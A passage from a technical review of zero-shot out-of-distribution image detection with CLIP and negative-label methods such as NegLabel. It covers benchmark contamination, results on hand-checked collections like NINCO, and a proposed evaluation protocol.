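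When averaged over 100 groups, the debiased score equals, up to a constant factor, NegLabel's grouped score with every negative weight multiplied by the same number. That number is about 2.3 if $\lambda$ equals the group size of 120. Without the subtraction it would be 2, because of the division by $1-\pi$. Multiplying the weights can change the ranking of images whose negative weight is spread unevenly over the groups, but the effect is probably small. Merging NegLabel's 100 groups into 50 also roughly doubles the negative weight per group, and it changed FPR95 by only 0.1 points.

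The argument depends on $\lambda$, which the paper's list of settings omits. With $\pi=0.5$ and 1,000 classes, the argument holds while $\lambda$ is well below 1,000. Near that value, $c-\pi/K$ approaches zero and the random noise starts to matter. Above it, the clearest ID images get a negative denominator and a negative score, which would ruin the detector unless the code sets a lower limit. The good results suggest that Peng and colleagues avoided this range.

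### Whether the words explain the gain

If the subtraction barely changes the ranking, the three-point gain must come from something else, most obviously the choice of words. NegLabel uses 10,000 words far from the ID labels, while the debiased method uses 12,000 words from crowded regions of the text space. The extra 2,000 words can't be the cause of the gain, since NegLabel's error barely changes around that list size.

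The derivation doesn't require choosing words from crowded regions, because $A$ is an average over the whole dictionary. A random sample would estimate $A$ without bias, and averaging all 70,000 words would take little computation. Picking words with close neighbours gives crowded regions too much weight. The error bound that Peng and colleagues prove also doesn't cover this method, because the bound assumes random draws.

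Changing the words can produce a gain of this size. When Rozumnyi and colleagues replaced WordNet words with class siblings and kept the same NegLabel score, FPR95 fell by 16 points. They estimate that an ideal list would lower it by another 45 points.

It is harder to explain why words chosen without regard to the ID labels should beat NegMining. Random words also ignore the ID labels, and their FPR95 is 34.69%, so typical words would have to be 12 points better than random ones. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026), an audit of zero-shot detectors, reports NegMining's selections for several sets of known classes, and 89.5% to 93.0% of the selected words were the same as for ImageNet. NegMining's list therefore depends only slightly on the ID labels, and a rule that ignores them could produce a similar list. For example, WordNet's thousands of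 Latin plant and animal names have similar forms, so CLIP may place them close together and far from most everyday class names, in which case both rules would tend to select them. Nobody has published the overlap between the two lists, so this explanation remains a guess.

Peng and colleagues vary the CLIP model, the image size, the dictionary and the settings, but they never test the effect of their chosen words separately from the effect of the subtraction. Two extra runs would do this, one using the NegLabel score with their 12,000 words and the other using the debiased score with NegMining's words. If the derivation above is right, the first run should give an FPR95 close to 22.37% and the second should stay close to 25.40%.

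To correct for collisions, the subtraction would need simulated words that behave like "african daisy" and "costa rica". Larger noise wouldn't provide them, because it moves a vector in random directions, most of which correspond to no word. The subcategories that NegRefine's filter deletes would be better candidates, because they are real words that fit the known classes. A user could average their weights to estimate $B$, though how well this would work is untested.

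### Adding independent tests

A more recent correction leaves the negative labels alone and adds tests that don't use them. De la Jara and colleagues combine any existing score with two measures based on the ID labels. The first, level, is how strongly the image matches its best ID label. The second, sharpness, is how far that match stands out from the average over all ID labels. Both also include evidence from image patches. A sample of unlabelled ID images turns each of the three scores into a percentile, and the final score is the lowest:

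$$G(x)=\min\{U_{\text{base}}(x),\,U_{\text{level}}(x),\,U_{\text{sharpness}}(x)\}$$

Here $U_{\text{base}}$ is the share of ID images that score no higher than $x$ on the original score, and the other two are defined the same way.

Taking the minimum need not make false rejections more likely, because the threshold also moves. If the three percentiles were independent, each cut-off would need to be at about 1.7% for 95% of ID images to pass all three. An image that a collision has pushed into the lowest 5% on the NegLabel score could then still be accepted if it was above the lowest 1.7% and did well on the other measures. Similarly, NegRefine's extra term lowers the required NegLabel score from 0.91 to 0.85. In both cases, the additional evidence helps with mild collisions but can't prevent the rejection of an image whose original score is very low.

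This guard lowers average FPR95, balanced across families of ID datasets, from 42.6% to 30.5% for MCM and from 38.1% to 28.8% for GL-MCM, a version of MCM that also uses image patches. Neither detector uses negative labels, so these figures don't measure how well the guard corrects collisions. The guard also needs ID images, and a user who has them could instead look for the colliding words directly.

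## Testing the detector

Most of the results so far come from one benchmark, which Rui Huang and Yixuan Li introduced in 2021. Its ID images come from ImageNet-1k, and its OOD images come from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. Huang and Li picked plant species and scene categories that they believed were missing from ImageNet-1k. Many of the pictures still show something that ImageNet-1k has a class for, so a detector can lower its measured error by rejecting images it should accept.

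### ID objects in the OOD images

For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each commonly used OOD collection. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from any ImageNet-1k class, even in the background, and left out unclear cases. They found such objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of the Textures images and 2.5% of the iNaturalist images. Ansari and colleagues extended the check to SUN and found them in 26.2% of the images.

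Some of the overlap comes from the categories themselves. Places has the categories "hayfield" and "cornfield", and ImageNet has the classes "hay" and "corn". In other pictures the ID object appears by chance, such as the zebras in many Textures images labelled "striped". Removing the overlapping categories is therefore not enough. A version of Textures without four of them, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", still had ID objects in about 20% of its images.

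A better model can score worse on such images. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a picture of an empty desert road includes a pole, which is an ImageNet class. A strong classifier recognises the pole, so its detector accepts the picture, and the benchmark counts this as an error. A weaker classifier misses the pole, so its detector rejects the picture, which the benchmark counts as correct.

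### What a perfect detector would score

A perfect detector would accept a Places picture with an ID object as readily as it accepts ImageNet's own pictures. At the FPR95 threshold it accepts 95% of ID images, so on Places it would accept 95% of the pictures with an ID object and none of the others:

$$0.95\times 59.5\%\approx 56.5\%$$

The estimate applies directly to the benchmark, because Bitterwolf and colleagues drew their sample from the same subset of Places, 9,822 images in 50 scene categories. With about 370 usable images, the sampling error is around 5 percentage points either way, so the perfect detector's FPR95 is between about 52% and 61%.

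The same calculation for the other collections gives the third column below:

| OOD collection | Images with an ID object | Perfect detector's FPR95 | NegLabel | CSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.91% | 1.54% |
| SUN | 26.2% | 24.9% | 20.53% | 13.66% |
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 35.59% | 29.32% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 43.56% | 25.52% |
| Average | 28.5% | 27.0% | 25.40% | 17.51% |

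Both methods have a lower average error than a perfect detector would. NegLabel accepts 35.59% of the Places images. Even if all the accepted images contained an ID object, NegLabel would still have rejected 40% of the Places images that contain one. By the same reasoning, CSP rejected at least half of the images that contain an ID object.

The reported AUROCs on Places, 91.64% for NegLabel and 90.31% for MCM, are also higher than a perfect detector's would be. Such a detector would rank the 40.5% of Places images without an in-distribution (ID) object below every ImageNet image and do no better than chance on the rest, which gives an AUROC of about 70%.

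Whether these rejections are mistakes depends on what the user wants. Someone who cares only about the main subject of a picture may be happy for the detector to reject a landscape with a small pole in it. But rejecting a hayfield when "hay" is a known class is hard to defend. On SUN and Places, a lower FPR95 is no longer evidence of better detection. This also affects newer work such as *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, which adapts to the test images and reports a 45.98% relative reduction in FPR95 compared with strong negative-label baselines. On Textures there was still room for improvement, and some of CSP's gain there may be real.

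Contamination can also change how detectors rank. Adaloglou and colleagues compared six detectors using a larger CLIP model. MCM had the highest AUROC on Places (92.32%) but the lowest on a hand-checked collection with almost no ID objects (92.50%). NegLabel with a list of 40,000 words had 90.39% on Places and 94.53% on the checked images. Someone comparing these two methods only on Places would therefore choose MCM, even though it did worse on the checked images.

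### Results on hand-checked images

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", to avoid these problems. They chose 64 classes outside ImageNet-1k, more than half of them species of animals, plants or fungi, and looked at every image themselves. They displayed a classifier's top five guesses beside each image to help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed ambiguous images and any with a partly visible ID object, which left 5,879 images.

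They also excluded images that matched only one of a class's names. For example, the ImageNet class for orangutans lists both the common name and the Latin name of the Bornean species. A photograph of a Sumatran orangutan fits only the common name, but it was still excluded. The synonyms that cause collisions in a word list therefore also matter when choosing test images.

On NINCO, NegLabel accepts more than two-thirds of the OOD images. The table gives FPR95 values from Ansari and colleagues for NegLabel, MCM and CLIPN, the version of CLIP with an extra trained text encoder:

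| OOD collection | MCM | CLIPN | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 32.20% | 19.11% | 1.91% |
| OpenImage-O | 41.03% | 30.36% | 28.62% |
| Clean | 57.79% | 41.56% | 41.22% |
| NINCO | 79.33% | 66.51% | 68.70% |
| Average | 52.59% | 39.39% | 35.11% |

NegLabel's lead over CLIPN comes entirely from the plant images in iNaturalist. On the other three collections, CLIPN averages 46.1% and NegLabel 46.2%. Matching CLIPN there is still a good result because NegLabel needs no training. NegLabel also beats MCM by 13 points on those three collections.

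Detectors trained on labelled ImageNet pictures do considerably better on NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 12 classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k alone, each with 11 ways of scoring an image. With the best scoring method for each classifier, FPR95 ranged from 53.7% to 64.1%. The best detector overall had an FPR95 of 27.5%. It used a classifier first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K and measured how far an image's features lay from those of the known classes.

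These figures slightly overstate how well the trained detectors perform, because picking the best score for each classifier uses the test results. They are also averages over the 64 classes instead of over all images, but this probably matters little, since MCM gets 79.8% averaged over classes and 79.33% over all images. For a user with labelled training images, a trained detector is a better first choice than a list of negative labels.

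The OpenOOD benchmark reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. NegLabel's FPR95 there is 27.34% on the far-OOD collections (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O) and 68.18% on the near-OOD ones (NINCO and SSB-hard). AdaNeg, which updates its negative vectors during use, lowers the far-OOD figure to 17.3% but the near-OOD figure only to 67.5%.

SSB-hard is also contaminated. It consists of ImageNet-21K classes close to those of ImageNet-1K, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 41.6% of the images they sampled from it. If those images remain in the test, a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 40%, so the NINCO half of the near-OOD result is more reliable.

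### Why distant words help least with near-OOD images

NegMining discards the words closest to the ID labels, including the names of the unfamiliar objects most similar to the known classes. For example, it may discard "donut" when bagels are a known class, and "quesadilla" when burritos are.

Leaving an image's correct name off the list does little harm when the image matches the known classes poorly, because a loosely related word is then enough to reject it. The omission matters more when the image closely resembles a known class. Suppose a photograph of a donut has a similarity of 0.29 to the known class "bagel", 0.31 to "donut" and 0.25 to the closest distant word. At a temperature of 0.01, ignoring all other labels, the score is 0.98 without "donut" on the list and 0.12 with it.

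Adding the right name may still not be enough in practice, because with 100 groups a single matching word barely changes the score.

Two findings support this account. In the earlier result from Rozumnyi and colleagues, a list of close siblings did much better than distant WordNet words on images similar to the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a detector built on a strong classifier accepted 98% of their photographs of Galápagos fur seals, mostly mistaking them for sea lions. But a classifier with "fur seal" among its classes labelled 92% of the same photographs correctly and called only 6% of them sea lions, so a network that had learned both names could usually tell the two animals apart.

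However, that network was trained on labelled pictures of fur seals, and CLIP may not separate the two as well. Running NegLabel on NINCO with the 64 true class names added to its list would show how much of the 68.70% error comes from missing words. If the error stayed high even without grouping, better words would not solve the problem.

### Shorter lists of known classes

NegLabel makes few errors on the usual four OOD collections when all the known classes are of one kind. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, its average FPR95 was 0.13% for 200 bird species, compared with 7.09% for MCM. The figures were 0.07% and 1.70% for pet breeds, and 0.40% and 1.86% for 101 kinds of food. Contamination matters less here, because a hayfield is OOD for a classifier whose known classes are all birds. But the tests are also easy, because hardly anything in the OOD collections resembles a bird species.

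A harder test used one subset of ImageNet classes as ID and another as OOD. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes two of these subsets. ImageNet-10 has high-resolution images of classes like those in CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-20 has 20 classes similar in meaning to those in ImageNet-10.

| Known classes | OOD images | MCM, FPR95 | NegLabel, FPR95 |
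|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 6.00% | 5.10% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 13.04% | 4.60% |
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-100 | 2.50% | 1.68% |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-10 | 60.00% | 40.20% |

NegLabel does better in every row, but the size of its lead is less certain. Its published figures with ImageNet-20 as the known classes range from 4.60% to 14.60%, and the highest would put it level with or behind MCM.

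The last row is the most informative because it leaves the most room for error. With 100 known classes instead of 10, each OOD image has many more chances to resemble one, and FPR95 differs by almost 40 points between the two tests in the lower half of the table. The result also depends on only 10 OOD classes. If the test uses ImageNet's validation set, ImageNet-10 contributes 50 pictures from each class, or 500 in total, so accepting every image from four classes would be enough to produce an FPR95 of 40%. The overall figure doesn't show whether NegLabel fails completely on a few classes or partly on all of them.

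Jiang and colleagues also tested NegLabel on birds against misleading backgrounds. The known classes were land birds and water birds, and the OOD images showed similar backgrounds without a bird. NegLabel's FPR95 was 9.50%, compared with 14.45% for MCM, so its negative labels seem to help when only the background looks familiar.

### Whether stronger encoders still need the words

Jiang and colleagues tested NegLabel with eight image-text models, using the same settings for each. Within the CLIP family, FPR95 fell from 30.70% with the small ResNet50 to 25.40% with CLIP-B/16 and 24.81% with the larger CLIP-L/14. With the other models, it ranged from 23.63% for AltCLIP to 39.66% for ALIGN, so the method works beyond CLIP, but not equally well with every model.

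Replacing CLIP-B/16 with CLIP-L/14 lowered FPR95 by only 0.6 points. Contamination may have hidden part of the improvement, because a stronger model recognises more of the ID objects in SUN and Places. On the four cleaner collections that Ansari and colleagues used, the same change lowered CSP's average FPR95 by 4.9 points.

Adaloglou and colleagues provide a more demanding test with ViT-H, a much larger model of the same type. They used six OOD collections with relatively little contamination and reran the older methods themselves. "IN-OOD" below is ImageNet-OOD, a set of 31,807 hand-picked images from 637 classes. The values are FPR95:

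| OOD collection | MCM | NegLabel, 10,000 words | NegLabel, 40,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 49.00% | 50.12% | 47.07% |
| ImageNet-O | 41.20% | 55.70% | 43.45% |
| OpenImage-O | 16.80% | 26.08% | 22.31% |
| iNaturalist | 16.15% | 2.46% | 6.75% |
| IN-OOD | 47.36% | 62.62% | 48.34% |
| Textures, 43 categories | 40.84% | 56.19% | 43.95% |
| Average | 35.22% | 42.19% | 35.31% |

With this encoder, the standard list of 10,000 distant words makes detection worse on every collection except iNaturalist. The longer list matches MCM on average only because of iNaturalist's plant images. Without them, the longer list does worse, averaging 41.0% compared with 39.0% for MCM.

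The whole dictionary does better than either list. When Adaloglou and colleagues used all of the roughly 79,000 WordNet nouns and adjectives except the ID labels, FPR95 fell to 32.00% and AUROC rose to 93.08%, compared with 92.46% for MCM. Negative labels can therefore help a strong encoder, but the gain is small, and choosing distant words removes it.

Their version of NegLabel uses seven prompt templates instead of the original's "The nice daisy.", sets a different temperature and omits grouping, which lowered AUROC in their tests. These changes make it hard to attribute the 10,000-word result to the encoder alone. But they found that shortening the list lowered AUROC with the smaller ViT-B, the size used for most earlier results.

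This conflicts with the results of Jiang and colleagues, whose error was lowest with 10,000 words. The OOD images may explain the difference. CSP, too, did best on the cleaner collections with 60% of its word pool instead of the standard 15%. Those collections contain more objects that resemble the known classes, so the closer words in a longer list probably help more there.

A method can gain on near-OOD images and lose on far-OOD ones, a trade-off that an average over all five collections would hide. ClusterMine, which takes its ID labels from the dictionary using unlabelled ID images, is an example. With ViT-B, its FPR95 on OpenOOD is 61.3% for the near-OOD collections and 38.8% for the far-OOD ones. It accepts 54.01% of NINCO and 67.69% of Textures.

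### Drawings, new photographs and damaged images

Negative labels have a clearer advantage when the ID images look different from ordinary ImageNet photographs. ImageNetV2 contains newly collected photographs of the same classes, and ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures altered by blur, artificial weather and similar damage. The table also includes the sketches, the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R and the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. All values are AUROC, and the ViT-H version of NegLabel uses 40,000 words:

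| ID images | MCM, CLIP-B/16 | NegLabel, CLIP-B/16 | MCM, ViT-H | NegLabel, ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90.82% | 94.21% | 92.46% | 92.27% |
| ImageNetV2 | 87.43% | 93.08% | 89.31% | 90.49% |
| Sketches | 82.26% | 93.59% | 89.13% | 93.06% |
| ImageNet-R | 76.68% | 94.54% | 83.66% | 91.70% |
| ImageNet-A | 72.16% | 87.94% | 72.20% | 84.43% |
| ImageNet-C | Not tested | Not tested | 76.24% | 86.33% |

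Jiang and colleagues obtained the CLIP-B/16 results on the usual four OOD collections, and Adaloglou and colleagues obtained the ViT-H results on their six. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, but they show the same pattern. The two methods are practically equal on ordinary ImageNet pictures with ViT-H, but NegLabel is 12 points ahead on ImageNet-A.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of the words from the effect of adding up the ID labels. Adaloglou and colleagues traced NegLabel's lead over ClusterMine on sketches and renditions to the official class names, so its good results there don't seem to come from choosing distant words.

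These tests don't show how well a detector would work with a fixed threshold. Both AUROC and FPR95 compare the altered ID images directly with the OOD images, so the threshold changes with every new set of ID images. In use, a detector would keep the threshold its user had set on ordinary photographs. If all sketches scored somewhat lower than photographs, the detector could reject a large share of them even though its AUROC on sketches was high. To measure this, a tester would have to set the threshold on photographs and count how many sketches the detector rejects.

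### Settings chosen on the test images

Jiang and colleagues compared prompts, list lengths, temperatures and numbers of groups on the same four out-of-distribution (OOD) collections that they used for their main result. A zero-shot user has no OOD images to tune on, so the published error may be lower than the error such a user would see.

The paper's tables allow a rough check of how much tuning lowered the error. We can choose a setting for each collection by looking only at the other three, then average the four results. For the length of the list, this picks 10,000 words every time, so the average FPR95 stays at 25.40%. The percentile, temperature and number of groups matter so little near their chosen values that tuning them can't have lowered the error much either.

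The best prompt changes with the collections used to choose it. Among the six templates whose results appear earlier, "The nice daisy." has the lowest average FPR95 over any three collections that include Textures. When Textures is left out, the bare class name has the lowest average, but its FPR95 on Textures is 59.34%, compared with 43.56% for "The nice daisy." If each collection's prompt is chosen using the other three, the average over all four rises from 25.40% to 29.3%. About 4 points of NegLabel's published result may therefore depend on using Textures to choose the prompt.

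This check covers only transfer between four similar collections. In the ViT-H results, going from 10,000 to 40,000 words lowered FPR95 by 7 points, which suggests that a list length tuned on these four collections may not suit another encoder or cleaner images. Adaloglou and colleagues argue that NegLabel needs a separate set of OOD images to choose settings such as list length. Their choice of 40,000 words seems open to the same criticism, because they also appear to have compared list lengths on their test collections.

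Others have reproduced the method's basic result on the usual benchmark. Chen and colleagues got an FPR95 of 25.55% with the standard 15% of WordNet, close to the original 25.40%. The settings carry over to other tasks with varying success.

### Moving to specialist images

The method has needed substantial changes for object detection. Zhang and colleagues replace the dictionary with 20 words from a language model and use these negative labels inside the detector to change how much weight it gives to background features. Their results support the general idea of negative labels more than they support NegLabel's particular list and score.

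Success on everyday photographs is weak evidence that the method will work on medical scans or satellite images. The method needs words that describe the unfamiliar images and an encoder that has learned to connect those words with such images. WordNet may have no names for the unusual findings on a scan, and even if it does, CLIP may not connect those names with the findings. Common English words failed on iNaturalist's plants, which shows how much vocabulary matters.

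Adaloglou and colleagues suggest that where no suitable vocabulary exists, a language model could draft one for a person to check. A quick test of the encoder is to collect a few dozen images of known specialist objects and see whether CLIP ranks their correct names above other specialist terms. If it doesn't, adding more words is unlikely to help.

### A test protocol

The following steps would avoid most of the problems described above:

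1. **Fix the settings first.** Choose the prompt, word list, temperature and number of groups on OOD collections that will not appear in the final results. ImageNet-OOD could serve for tuning, with NINCO, OpenImage-O and iNaturalist kept for the report. Run MCM with the same encoder and prompt, so that a better prompt doesn't count as a gain from negative labels.

2. **Check the OOD images against the actual class list.** Inspect about 400 random images from each collection and estimate the share that contains an ID object. Multiplying that share by 0.95 gives the FPR95 of a perfect detector. Remove the contaminated images if possible, and otherwise publish this figure beside the result. A collection that is clean for ImageNet-1k may not be clean for another set of classes.

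3. **Report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately.** Include objects that people could easily confuse with the known classes, such as donuts for a classifier that knows bagels. Add some plain black, white and grey images, which a camera fault could produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest counting a detector as failing such a test if it accepts more than 10% of them. Some of the detectors that did well on their photographs accepted every plain white image.

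4. **Fix the threshold before looking at the test results.** Take the 5th percentile of the scores of some ID images and leave those images out of the test. With 500 of them, the share of new ID images that the detector rejects will usually be between 3% and 7%. Report that share together with the share of OOD images it accepts. Then apply the same threshold to sketches, damaged pictures or whatever changes the application is likely to meet.

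5. **Count errors by class on both sides.** With 50 test images per known class and a 5% rejection rate, a typical class loses two or three images. If a class loses ten or more, look for a collision in the word list. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such class in 1,000. For the OOD images, publish the error for each class as well as the average, since a user may care about only a few of them.

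6. **Repeat the random steps and resample the classes.** Run at least ten seeds if the method shuffles its groups, samples words or pairs adjectives with nouns at random. Seeds do not capture the uncertainty from the choice of OOD classes, which can be larger. If the error varied between NINCO's 64 classes with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average would be uncertain by about 7 points either way. To compare two methods, draw the 64 classes repeatedly with replacement and recalculate the difference between the methods each time. If the sign of the difference often changes, the test hasn't shown which one is better.
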